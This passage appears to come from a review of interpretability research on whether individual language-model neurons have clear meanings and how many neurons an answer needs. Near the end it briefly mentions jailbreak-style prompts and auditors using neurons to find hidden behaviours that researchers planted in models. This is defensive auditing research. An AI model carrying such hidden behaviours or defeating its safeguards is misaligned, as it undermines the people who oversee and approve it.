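Faithfulness differs from fidelity because it compares average margins, so a circuit could score 1 and still give the wrong verb in some sentences. The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, since the attention blocks kept running during the test.

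Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

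### Whether single neurons have a meaning

A list of 200 neurons helps a reader only if someone can say what each one does. For several years most researchers thought this was usually impossible. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it examined, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

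The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to name, but they only approximate the original network, much as a surrogate model does. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from such features. Earlier comparisons had measured the combined output of a whole block of neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

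In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of these halves have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. Researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

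On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its inputs unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The subjects seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%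 or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These findings support the assumption of decompositional methods that hidden units can be described one at a time, but not their assumption that a few such descriptions combine into a short rule. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts.

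### How many neurons an answer needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated functions, such as one that usually activates on text about Colorado but occasionally on text about tornadoes.

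They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. Even if each neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one word of an answer.

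The limit on prediction error is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit, because the circuit explains only the choice between two forms of a verb, while the limit covers everything the model has to get right about the next token. A person can therefore hope to read the neurons behind a specific behaviour, but has to know which behaviour to examine.

inneratom-ai also questions how clean the neurons are in models that send each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, as the one in the companion paper does. In two models of this type, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the model sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made them look almost as selective, so much of the order came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

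The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions still hold for nonsense, patterns new to the model, and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Someone who has to approve a model cares most about these cases, because faults that show up on ordinary text are easier to find without looking inside.

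There is some evidence that neurons can help with this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training, though researchers had planted those behaviours, so there was certainly something to find.
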